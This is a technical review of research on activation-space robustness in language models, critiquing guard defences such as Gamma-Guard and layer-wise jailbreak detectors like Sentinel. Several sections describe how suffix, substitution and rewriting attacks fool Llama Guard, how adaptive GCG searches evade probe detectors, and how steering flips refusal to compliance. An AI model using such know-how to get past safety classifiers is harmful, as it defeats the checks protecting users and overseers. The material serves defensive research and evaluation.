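A state can move further in some directions than in others before the output jumps. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved 1,000 states in small steps, either towards another real state or towards a random vector with matching mean and covariance. The output changed most steeply after an average distance of about 21 in the first case and 26 in the second, compared with a typical state's length of 56.

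The gap is modest because the random vectors followed the statistics of real states. Heimersheim and Mendel found that directions drawn evenly from the whole space had much less effect than random directions of this kind. They also reported that directions towards real states were especially sensitive. In a later note in their post, they said they were less confident in that result because Lee and Heimersheim (2024) had shown, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, that an apparently unusual sensitivity could disappear with a better random baseline.

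Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reduced this problem by comparing directions with mixtures of those same directions. They rotate a state a towards a unit vector d at right angles to it:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d

This norm-matched rotation changes the state's direction but keeps its length. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which the shift in the second-to-last layer exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the peak response of the less responsive direction.

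To find directions that stand for a concept, they averaged the differences between paired prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their 33 concepts included gender, wealth, refusal and several languages. In Gemma-2-9B, single concept directions tended to break the plateau at smaller angles than mixtures of two. At every angle tested, the directions for wealth and gender had a larger effect than random directions on at least 63 percent of the prompts. In a toy network with known features, single features broke the plateau first, mixtures later and random directions last.

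An exponent p expresses how much later the mixtures break it. If two directions break the plateau at the same angle α₁, their formula implies that an even mixture breaks it when

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁

With p = 2, the mixture needs the same angle as the single directions. The median p was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. At p = 2.30, sin α has to be about 5 percent larger for the mixture than for the single directions. This effect is small, but it appeared consistently in six models from different families, and with other layers, thresholds and distance measures. Gradually turning the concept directions towards random ones lowered p to about 2.

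The test came from a theory about models that represent more features than they have dimensions. Such features overlap slightly, so each one causes faint interference in many others. The theory predicts that the layers suppress this interference but let a strong change along one feature through, a property that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call feature-specific error correction. They acknowledge that the plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness that the model learned, or that the layers could be returning states to a curved surface on which natural states lie. Their measurements show that concept directions have a special status, but not that the layers correct errors.

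### A circle through an internal state

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space around natural states, meaning those that real text produces. Their probe is a circle through a state x:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a unit vector at right angles to it. The circle passes through x at 0 degrees and through −x at 180 degrees. They run every point on it through one or more layers and measure how fast the output moves as θ increases. High speed means that the layers stretch that part of the circle, and low speed means that they compress it relative to the rest.

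In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural states lay in low-speed regions, with speed peaking about 90 degrees away on either side. Finlayson and colleagues call these regions attracting basins. Synthetic states also lay in such regions, whether the researchers drew them from a normal distribution with the natural mean and covariance or made them by shuffling each entry among natural states.

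When the circle passed through two natural states, the speed rose to a peak between them, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier. Two synthetic states generally shared one basin with no barrier between them. A classifier that used only the barrier's height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic state. These differences appeared only after the circle had passed through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. After a single layer, the speed profiles did not differ significantly.

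Natural states usually get longer from layer to layer, but synthetic ones got shorter at many layers. After more layers, the synthetic states' growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move an unnatural state into a more natural region.

The speed measurement alone doesn't justify the word "attracting", because the probe compares parts of the circle with one another. If the layers multiplied small differences by 1.5 inside a basin and by 6 at the barrier, the map would look the same, but two states inside the basin would still move apart. The probe shows that the layers stretch the space unevenly. The claim that they shrink differences inside a basin is an inference, supported by the behaviour of the synthetic states.

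The high AUROC measures how well the barrier distinguishes natural states, which come from text, from vectors that a researcher constructed. A jailbreak is text, so its states count as natural, and the high AUROC does not show that the barrier detects attacks.

### The refusal and compliance basins

Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal states to change what it writes. Finlayson and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B Instruct by subtracting the average state at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. They then measured how much the layers stretch the space along this direction at each token of the model's answer.

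When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its states lay in a basin on the compliance side, and many of the maps had a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When it refused "How do I poison someone?", many of the maps were reversed, with the deeper basin on the refusal side. Finlayson and colleagues then returned to the harmless question and moved the state at the first token of the answer into the refusal basin, and the model refused to answer. The states of later tokens mostly lay in the refusal basin too, although the researchers hadn't moved them. One push was enough here, though it was stronger than the weak push that steering normally applies at every token.

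These maps show individual answers and do not give a success rate. The later tokens may also have a simpler explanation than the basins. Once a model has written the first words of a refusal, it will most likely continue refusing. The push also changed compliance to refusal, whereas a jailbreak must do the opposite. Finlayson and colleagues did not test whether jailbreaks cross this barrier.

They did measure a success rate for steering between languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the difference between the average Chinese and the average English state at layer 16 often makes the model continue an English text in Chinese. They compared a fixed steering strength, tuned on sample text, with an adaptive strength that placed each state at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table gives the percentage of tokens that the model still chose from another language.

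| Steering strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive, from the basins | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The differences are statistically significant, so the basins help predict how large a change has to be. But the adaptive method achieved only 9 percent of the possible improvement on Wikipedia text and 37 percent on other web text, so the right strength for a given token must depend mostly on other factors.

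### A vector that fades while its effect spreads

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" to the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tracked the disturbance through the later layers. The part of the disturbance along the added vector decayed exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1. They conclude that the network actively dampens perturbations.

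Both measures can give this result even when the perturbation doesn't shrink. If the layers turn a perturbation of (1, 0) into (0.1, 2), its projection onto the original direction falls by 90 percent while its length doubles. The cosine similarity also rises when the residual stream outgrows the perturbation. If the stream has a length of 10 and a perturbation at right angles to it has a length of 5, the similarity is 0.89. If the stream then grows to 40 and the perturbation stays at 5, the similarity rises to 0.99.

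The disturbance also continued to affect the output. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences in a prompt and asked the model to identify that sentence. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The accuracy of predictions decoded from the final token's state rose from 28 percent at layer 4 to 72 percent at layer 20. Attention can carry the effect of a disturbance to another token even as the original vector fades.

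When vectors were added from about layer 11 onwards, the model's answers were no better than guesses. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to the decay, but a vector added later passes through fewer layers, so it has less opportunity to decay. Their other explanation, that too few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer, is more convincing. The comparison also disadvantages late layers, because the added vectors had the same range of lengths at every layer, while the residual stream gets longer with depth.

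### When a disturbance grows and when it shrinks

A toy model shows how the same layers can shrink one perturbation and grow another. Suppose the state is a single number x, and each layer replaces it with tanh(2x). Over many layers, any positive state moves toward about 0.96 and any negative state toward about −0.96. If the original state is 0.96, a perturbation that moves it to 0.1 shrinks as later layers bring the state back toward 0.96. A perturbation that moves it to −0.1 grows, because later layers take the state toward −0.96.

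| After layer | Distance from the original, starting at 0.1 | Distance from the original, starting at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.89 |

The smaller disturbance almost disappears, while the slightly larger one nearly doubles. Each layer divides a small difference by about 6 near 0.96 but multiplies it by 2 near 0, so the gain at either point would give a wrong prediction for the other.

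In real models, how much a perturbation grows or shrinks depends on its size, its direction and the distance measure. Jaca and colleagues found that the response to tiny random perturbations is proportional to their size. This is compatible with a plateau, because a plateau only has to be much flatter than its edge. The gain of 615 in Llama 3.1 8B applies to the single most sensitive direction at the embeddings, while most plateau experiments move a state in random or concept directions.

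Jaca and colleagues also found a similar pattern across the tokens of an answer. After a small perturbation, the two runs usually wrote the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their final states sometimes shrank. Choosing a token removes small differences in the scores unless they change which token the model writes. Once the runs wrote different tokens, their answers quickly diverged. Roughly 10 percent of pairs followed another pattern.

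The basins could plausibly reconcile growth with recovery, but the evidence is incomplete. The experiments establish the plateaus, their sharp edges and the influence of direction, but not how the gain changes as a state approaches and crosses a boundary. Shinkle and Heimersheim come closest to measuring this with their Jacobians in GPT-2 Large, which cover only the feed-forward parts. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for whole layers of Llama, but they used ordinary Wikipedia text rather than states moving across a boundary.

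### Consequences for guards

Plateaus are another reason why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. If a developer randomly perturbs a model and its answers stay stable, the test has mostly measured how wide the plateaus are in directions to which the model is insensitive. Plateaus can also weaken noise used as a defence, because the later layers may shrink the noise before it disrupts the attack.

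If attacks do cross a boundary, a detector may work better at a later layer. Unlike linear layers, the layers in the toy model pull the states on each side together and push the two sides apart, which makes the sides easier to tell apart. A late detector would still misclassify an attack that started on the harmless side of the boundary, but that attack would also lose its effect.

The size of a correction could determine whether it works. Suppose an attack has moved the toy state to −0.96 and five layers remain. A correction of 0.9 leaves the state just below zero, and the remaining layers return it to −0.88. A correction of 1.0 moves it just above zero, and the layers then bring it to 0.81. If only one layer remains, a correction of 1.0 brings the state to 0.08, so a late corrector has to supply almost the whole change itself.

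In the image denoiser, any error left by an early correction grew in the later layers. With basins, a leftover error can shrink if the correction has brought the state back across the boundary, so an early guard would need to make a large enough correction, but not a perfect one. However, the toy model leaves out attention. The attacker's text stays in the prompt, so attention in later layers could bring back its influence from tokens that the guard has not corrected.

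A developer can also try to nudge a model with a system prompt, instructions placed before the user's text. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared internal states with and without such prompts, and counted a layer as changed if the similarity score fell below 0.95. In 14 models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3 percent of layers. Safety instructions changed 7.3 percent, about the same as the 4.9 percent for near-empty prompts. Usama and Chang see this as a reason jailbreaks get past safety instructions.

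The finding is only indirect evidence that later layers undo a weak correction. The similarity score falls with the square of the perturbation's size, so a change one tenth as large lowers it by only about a hundredth as much. A probe could identify the type of prompt at every layer, so the prompt's effect had not disappeared. The 100 test questions were general, so a safety instruction had little to change. An instruction that removed all restrictions produced nearly the same pattern across layers as the safety instructions did, so we cannot tell from the pattern whether a prompt makes the model safer.

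A more direct test would apply corrections of several sizes at several layers to the same attacked prompts. If basins matter, the final state should stay close to that of the attacked run until the correction reaches a certain size, then switch to that of the clean run. Measuring that size at each layer would show how strong a guard has to be there.

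## Gamma-Guard: adapters placed at the embeddings of a guard model

Guard models are usually transformers too, so an attack on one is a perturbation that passes through its layers. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to classify prompts and answers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The guard writes whether a text is safe or unsafe. Its score is the probability of the first token it writes, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. An attacker only has to push that probability across a threshold to get a harmful text past the guard.

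*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the embeddings are the best place to correct an attack on a guard model, because the attack enters there as noise, which the model then amplifies over roughly 20 layers. The paper's correction raised accuracy under attack from a few percent to around 90 percent. But the correction also acts on attention deeper in the network, and it worked much less well without that part.

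### What the plots of Llama Guard show

Lv and colleagues attacked Llama Guard by appending suffixes, replacing words and rewriting sentences. In their opening example, the guard flags a string of obscenities but misses the same string when gibberish follows it.

They looked for the cause using prompts from XSTest, a test suite of harmless questions that sound dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them. In plots of the internal states along their three main directions of variation, the attacked prompts are already displaced from the originals at layer 0, the embeddings, and lie further from them at layer 32.

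The claim that perturbations grow over 20 layers is plausible, but it rests on how far apart the points look in these plots, which don't measure a gain. Some displacement at layer 0 is unavoidable, because different tokens have different embeddings. The wider gap at layer 32 could come from the growth of the residual stream itself, which would spread all the points out even if the relative gain were 1. The plots also show only three of 4,096 directions, so they may miss most of a perturbation.

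Lv and colleagues also decoded the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" from the state at every layer. These probabilities looked the same for the original and attacked prompts through layer 27 and differed only in the last five layers. The researchers conclude that a defence should act before layer 27, ideally at the embeddings.

The states differ from the start, while the probabilities agree for 27 layers. This is possible because the probabilities depend on only a few directions of the state. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the verdict depends only on the second. A perturbation of (5, 0) doesn't affect the verdict. If a late layer turns it into (0, 5), the verdict can change even though the perturbation's length is the same. The probability curves could therefore stay together until layer 27 and then split even if the attack's effect on the state was large from the start and didn't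 grow at that layer.

The decoding method may also be partly responsible. Lv and colleagues appear to have used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate state as if the network ended there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in another model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, this method favours some vocabulary items over others until the end of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the method's failure in early layers as well established. The guard could have computed its verdict long before converting it into a word.

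Some evidence suggests that it does. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the layers of Llama Guard 3 8B. The probes reached F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96 at layer 12 and 0.94 at layer 32. So a probe can separate safe from unsafe text fifteen layers before the decoded curves diverge. The experiment did not include attacks, so we don't know whether an attack would already fool the probe at layer 12.

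Even taken at face value, the curves don't support choosing layer 0 over layer 26, since both come before the split. The preference for the embeddings depends entirely on the amplification claim.

### An adapter that cannot see context

The main component is a small network, the adapter, which adds a correction to each embedding x:

x̃ = x + γ Δ(x), with Δ(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)

W₁ compresses the 4,096 entries to 512, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to 4,096. The scalar γ starts at or near zero, so the guard at first behaves as it did before. Training changes only the added parts. The two matrices contain about 4.2 million weights, or 0.05 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model. Lv and colleagues put the total for all components below 0.1 percent and the added running time at about 2 percent.

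W₂ starts at zero, and the paper allows γ to start at exactly zero too. If it does, the derivative for γ is zero because Δ(x) is zero, and the derivative for W₂ is zero because γ is zero, so the correction to the embeddings would stay at zero throughout training. Giving γ a tiny random starting value, which the paper also allows, avoids this.

A more serious limitation is that Δ processes each token's vector separately. An embedding depends only on the token, so the trained adapter shifts a given token the same way in every prompt. In effect, it replaces the guard's embedding table with a new one. It can change the vectors that later layers receive for a fragment of gibberish, but it can't use context to distinguish an ordinary word in an attack from the same word in a harmless prompt.

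The attention correction can affect how tokens interact. In selected layers, it adds a mask M to the attention scores before the softmax turns them into weights:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M), with M = tanh(W_m h)

Here Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is their dimension, and h contains features from the adapter. The aim is to restore the model's focus on the words that matter, because an attack spread attention away from those words in the attention maps that Lv and colleagues plotted.

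Since tanh keeps every entry of M between −1 and 1, the mask can change the ratio between two tokens' weights by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. If a suffix draws half of a token's attention, one corrected layer can cut that share to about 12 percent, but not to zero. Several corrected layers could reduce it further. Although the mask is applied deep in the network, the features in h come from the embeddings, so it carries no information about context apart from the tokens' positions.

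The last component is a low-pass filter in the first few layers. It treats each entry of the state as a signal that varies from token to token, splits the signal into slow and fast waves, and removes the fast ones. The idea is that adversarial noise changes faster between tokens than meaning does.

That is only partly true of language. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) applied such filters to BERT's states. Keeping only the slowest waves improved topic classification of documents, but the fastest waves were most useful for identifying parts of speech. A guard's decision often depends on single words. For example, *XSTest* (2023) pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

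A change to one token spreads its squared length evenly over all frequencies. A filter that keeps a quarter of the frequencies therefore halves the length of the change, whether the token is part of an attack or the only harmful word in the prompt. Lv and colleagues don't report the filter's cutoff or test the guard without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

### The training target

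Gamma-Guard trains its adapters on only 600 examples, 300 original and 300 attacked. The loss compares the adapted guard's probabilities at the last token with those of the unmodified guard. As printed, the formula gives both guards the same input. This can't be how the adapters were trained, because they would learn to copy the unmodified guard's mistakes, and leaving γ at zero would already minimize the loss.

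The target for an attacked prompt is presumably the unmodified guard's output on the original prompt. Training then uses the error at the output to learn a correction at the input, as in Liao and colleagues' image denoiser, so the adapter doesn't need to restore the original embeddings exactly.

### Why a small correction cannot cancel the noise

Lv and colleagues support the design with a first-order argument. Suppose an attack changes an embedding from x to x + e, where e is small, and let J be the Jacobian of Δ. After the adapter, the difference between the attacked and the original embedding is

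(I + γJ) e

They write γJ − I instead, and argue that the result is much shorter than e because γ is below 1 and the bottleneck keeps J small. But a small γJ implies the opposite. By the triangle inequality,

‖(I + γJ) e‖ ≥ (1 − ‖γJ‖) ‖e‖

so if the largest singular value of γJ is 0.1, at least 90 percent of the noise remains. Their minus sign doesn't rescue the argument, since −e is as long as e. To cancel the noise, γJe has to be close to −e, which means that the correction must be about as large as the noise itself.

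Even then, the bottleneck limits how much noise the adapter could cancel. The adapter has 512 hidden units, so J has a rank of at most 512, and noise in at least 3,584 independent directions passes through unchanged. If the noise is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the best possible J leaves 87.5 percent of the noise's squared length, or about 94 percent of its length. ReLU tightens the limit further, because hidden units that are switched off for a token contribute nothing to J.

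This is less damaging than it sounds because attacks don't spread evenly over all directions, and a few directions account for most of the squared gain in Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model. An adapter trained on the final output could learn to cancel noise in those directions and ignore the rest. But J acts the same way on every small change to a given embedding, so if it cancels a direction, the later layers also lose any harmless differences along it.

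The argument also fits the actual attacks poorly, because swapping a token is not a small change and an appended token has no original vector to compare with. The adapter also changes the embeddings of clean prompts, since γ is fixed after training and the adapter adds γΔ(x) to every embedding it receives. Lv and colleagues suggest otherwise when they set the noise to zero and conclude that x̃ = x. So the case for Gamma-Guard has to depend on the experiments.

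### Accuracy under twelve attacks

Lv and colleagues tested two generations of Llama Guard on prompts from three datasets, XSTest, BeaverTails and AdvBench. They used twelve attacks, with 100 examples for each combination of attack and dataset. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over the attacks. The last column is the accuracy on clean prompts, which was the same for all three datasets.

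| Guard model | BeaverTails | XSTest | AdvBench | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 22.2 | 100 |
| with Gamma-Guard | 94.2 | 92.3 | 86.8 | 92 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 5.2 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 100 |
| with Gamma-Guard | 95.1 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 94 |

These gains are too large to be chance, since an accuracy of 94 percent on 100 examples has a margin of error of about 5 points. The comparison with *STShield* (2025), a defence that trains a chat model to append a verdict to its own answers, is less informative. Lv and colleagues adapted it, and it averaged about 70 percent, but it was not designed for guard models and they acknowledge that it may perform differently on them.

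The results don't show clearly which attacks are hardest. With Llama Guard 3 on AdvBench, the lowest scores were 66 and 73 percent, for two attacks that rewrite whole sentences. Lv and colleagues call such rewriting the main remaining weakness. But with Llama Guard 2 on the same dataset, the lowest scores were 70 percent for each of the two suffix attacks, while the scores for the two rewriting attacks were 79 and 83 percent.

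Llama Guard 3 scored 100 percent on the clean prompts because Lv and colleagues accepted a label only if Llama Guard 3, an OpenAI moderation tool and human checkers all agreed on it. Sawtell and colleagues measured an F1 score of only 0.71 for the same guard on a test set without this selection. The drop of 8 points therefore measures how often the adapter makes a correct verdict wrong, but not how it affects prompts on which the guard was already wrong or the three judges disagreed.

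### Recognising the attack instead of the harm

In 14 of the 36 combinations of attack and dataset, Llama Guard 3 with the adapter scored higher on attacked prompts than on clean ones. If the adapter only removed noise, attacked prompts should score no higher than clean ones. Some of the differences are within the margin of error, but scores reached 100 percent on two BeaverTails attacks and two AdvBench attacks, compared with 92 percent on clean prompts.

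Image classifiers have shown a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a classifier on images attacked with a simple one-step method, and it became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They concluded that it had learned to recognise how the attack was constructed, which revealed the correct label. Gamma-Guard could have learned a similar shortcut, treating gibberish or strange synonyms as signs that a prompt is unsafe. That would work well on attacked harmful prompts without recovering their meaning.

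Testing the guard on harmless prompts with the same alterations would reveal this, because a guard that relied on the shortcut would flag them. AdvBench can't supply such prompts because its harmful-behaviours set consists entirely of harmful instructions, 520 in all, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) notes. XSTest has 250 safe prompts alongside 200 unsafe ones, but Lv and colleagues report a single accuracy for each attack, with no separate figure for false alarms.

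The training and test attacks also overlap. The 600 training examples come from the same three datasets as the test prompts, and the attacked examples use the same broad families of suffixes, substitutions and rewrites. The paper doesn't state that the test excluded prompts used in training. Guards often do much worse on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on public benchmark prompts to 33.8 percent on new ones. In *DARWIN* (2026), a guard trained against a fixed pool of attacks failed on 49 percent of attacks from families left out of its training.

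Lv and colleagues report no attack aimed at the guard and adapter together. Targeting the guard can make an attack much harder to detect. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B recognised all 50 harmful prompts when the attacker optimised suffixes only against the chat model, but one of 50 when the attacker also optimised them against the guard.

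If the attacks on Gamma-Guard were tuned to the original embeddings, almost any change to those embeddings might have disrupted some of the attacks. Without a control that shifts the embeddings randomly by as much as the adapter does, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from what the adapter learned.

### Embeddings alone, or several layers?

The most useful experiment on placement is an ablation in which Lv and colleagues kept the correction at the embeddings and varied how many layers also had an attention correction. They tested Llama Guard 3 with five of the attacks, applied to BeaverTails prompts. Below, we assume that the count of corrected layers starts at layer 0.

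| Attention correction | Corrected layers | Accuracy under attack, range (percent) | Average | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, embeddings only | 0 | 58–72 | 66.4 | 94 |
| Every 15 layers | 3 | 86–98 | 92.4 | 90 |
| Every 10 layers | 4 | 86–98 | 91.6 | 90 |
| Every 5 layers | 7 | 94–98 | 96.8 | 92 |
| Every layer | 32 | 94–98 | 96.4 | 90 |

The adapter at the embeddings alone raised the guard's average on these five attacks by 60 points, from 6.4 percent without any protection. But the guard still misclassified about a third of the attacked prompts, compared with about 3 percent when attention corrections were added every five layers. The doubts about the test prompts apply to every row, so this comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. It contradicts the idea that, because the noise starts early, an early correction is enough.

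The differences among the other rows are much smaller. Correcting every layer did no better than correcting every five layers, although Lv and colleagues describe it as the strongest defence. Their main experiment used the same guard and dataset, yet its scores for these five attacks differed from those in the five-layer row by up to 6 points. Even the gap between three corrected layers and seven is therefore uncertain.

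It is less clear that the improvement comes from depth. The attention correction can change how much one token influences another, which the adapter can't do at any strength. Every spacing Gamma-Guard tests includes layer 0, but none of its tests corrects attention at that layer alone, so a single mask there might provide much of the benefit. Gamma-Guard also doesn't test the adapter at a later layer, where the states already contain context and the same small network could treat a word differently in different prompts.

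The results still suggest that correcting the guard in several places works better than correcting it only at the embeddings. They don't support avoiding the last five layers, because every version with attention corrections has one at layer 30, after the decoded verdicts have split.

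## Where along the layers harmful prompts and jailbreaks can be told apart

A probe on Llama Guard could separate safe from unsafe text well before the last layer, and this is also possible in ordinary chat models. Several groups have measured, layer by layer, where a harmful prompt becomes recognisable and whether a jailbreak hides it. The signal strengthens with depth in one study, peaks in the middle layers in another, and weakens towards the end in a third. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things and measured them in different ways.

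### A probe at every layer

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) trained a separate probe on each layer of several open chat models. Each probe is a small network with 100 hidden units. It takes as input only the state at the prompt's last token, where attention can collect information from all earlier tokens. The training set contained 1,000 sexual prompts and 1,000 descriptions of pleasant scenes at home.

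In Qwen3-4B, the probe was almost useless at the embeddings, worked well after the first layer, and was nearly perfect in the deeper layers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already found the same jump in models from five families in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. Their probes' accuracy at telling malicious questions from normal ones was about chance level at the embeddings, nearly 80 percent one layer later, and more than 95 percent after a few more layers.

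Detection fails at the embeddings because it uses only the last token, whose embedding contains nothing about the words before it. A detector that reads every token doesn't have this problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated harmful from harmless datasets with 84 to 100 percent accuracy by counting words and short word sequences, without using a language model. The jump after the first layer is therefore not a reason to avoid an early guard, as long as the guard can combine information from several tokens.

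### How far an altered prompt drifts

Liu and colleagues also measured the perturbation itself. They altered harmful prompts in 16 ways, for example by adding a prefix claiming that the following content is fictional, a suffix making the same claim about the content above, a role-play instruction or an unrelated remark about flowers. At each layer l they computed C_l, the cosine similarity between the original and altered states at the last token. They then averaged the distances over all L layers:

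ACI = (1/L) Σ (1 − C_l)

This average is called the Attack Consistency Index. It is 0 if the alteration leaves the direction of the state unchanged at every layer. If the two states at a layer have the same length, the distance between them is √(2(1 − C_l)) times that length.

The published curves cover sample prompts in one model, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Changes to meaning or sentence structure lowered the similarity to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the first layers, and it stayed roughly level through the middle of the network. For changes to meaning, such as role-play, it dropped below 0.6 after layer 25. By the formula above, the perturbation was about 0.7 times as long as the state near the input and about 0.9 times as long near the output, so it grew by only about a quarter relative to the state. The perturbation was large from the start, which supports the idea that rewritten prompts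 don't depend on high gain.

Liu and colleagues interpret the drop in similarity in the late layers as the point where the model overrides its refusal. The similarity curve can't establish this, because the last layers prepare the next token, and any two prompts that lead to different next tokens could diverge there. Comparing pairs of harmless prompts would show how much of the drop is related to refusal.

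The table gives the index for four types of alteration. The index measures distance from both the original harmful prompt and a harmless prompt with a similar meaning.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-7B, from harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, from harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, from harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, from harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Inserted element | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
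| Change of meaning | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Suffix | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The prefixes and suffixes contain the same claims about the prompt, but the index is five times as high for suffixes. Liu and colleagues describe prefixes as stealthy and suffixes as disruptive. A simpler explanation is that a suffix puts new words directly before the position where the state is read. The index may therefore depend as much on the position of the added text as on how strongly it affects the model. Because the index averages over layers, it also can't be used to choose a layer.

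The size of the drift also predicted detection poorly. Prefixes moved the state very little, yet in both of these models probes in early layers caught them and probes in deep layers often missed them. Suffixes moved the state most and mainly disrupted probes in the middle layers. This can happen because a small shift can cross a probe's decision boundary, while a large one can run parallel to it. The drift peaked in the last layers for one type of alteration, but the best layer for detection depended on the alteration. Liu and colleagues place the strongest separation between 50 and 70 percent of depth, but for unaltered prompts in Qwen3-4B it remained near perfect through the last layer.

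### A detector that combines layers

Since probes at different depths missed different alterations, Liu and colleagues combined several layers in a detector they call Sentinel. They first discard every layer whose probe has a low AUROC. For each remaining layer, they list the probe's scores on each type of harmful prompt. Starting with the best layer, they add another only if its list differs enough from the lists of the layers already chosen. They join the states from the chosen layers into one vector and train a small classifier on it. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the procedure chose layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36, it chose eight layers between 1 and 32.

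The study covers seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but gives detection results by benchmark for only the six smaller ones. On three collections of harmful prompts, many of them disguised to get past filters, Sentinel's accuracy was 88 to 99.5 percent, compared with 52 to 83 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B.

A fourth benchmark, Labelled, mixes tweets with other text. Sentinel's accuracy there was about 84 percent in every model, but its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78. The published precision and recall imply that about 84 percent of the texts were toxic, so a detector that flagged everything would have had about the same accuracy. They also imply that Sentinel flagged 91 to 100 percent of the harmless texts, depending on the model. On the other three benchmarks, Sentinel raised no false alarms. The harmless texts there may have resembled the home scenes from its training. If so, Sentinel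 had partly learned to recognise home scenes and flag everything else.

Liu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the probes' weights. The attacker appends exclamation marks to a harmful prompt, then uses a GCG-based search to replace them with tokens that lower the detector's score. Against a probe on a single layer, this always succeeded, after 13 steps on average. Against Sentinel, the success rate levelled off at no more than 58 percent, with up to 500 steps allowed. Combining layers made the search harder, but a 58 percent success rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim of more than 94 percent detection accuracy under adaptive attack. The attack, as described, minimised only the detector's score, so a suffix that evaded Sentinel wouldn't necessarily have made the model comply.

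In a stricter version, the attacker also had to keep the internal states close to those of the original, refused prompt. This attack consistently failed, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that such attacks are practically infeasible. But a real attacker has no reason to accept that restriction, so the failure is little evidence of robustness.

### Uncertainty along the prompt

Probes need training data, and what they learn depends on it. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used a signal that needs almost no training. They used the logit lens to decode the intermediate state at every token of a prompt. This gives a probability distribution for the next token at each position t, and its entropy

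H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all vocabulary entries v. The entropy is low if one token is almost certain and high if many are about equally likely.

They then measured whether entropy tends to rise or fall along the prompt. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of positions where entropy rises minus the number where it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. For the entropies 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, one of the six pairs rises and five fall, so τ is −4/6, or about −0.67. Monotonicity is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, monotonicity in this example is 2/3. Harmful prompts had a stronger downward trend in Llama and Qwen but a stronger upward trend in Gemma, so the direction has to be set for each model.

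The table gives the AUROC of τ at different depths, averaged over six combinations of harmful and harmless datasets.

| Approximate depth | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.622 | 0.770 | 0.678 |
| 40% | 0.600 | 0.765 | 0.758 |
| 55% | 0.651 | 0.819 | 0.832 |
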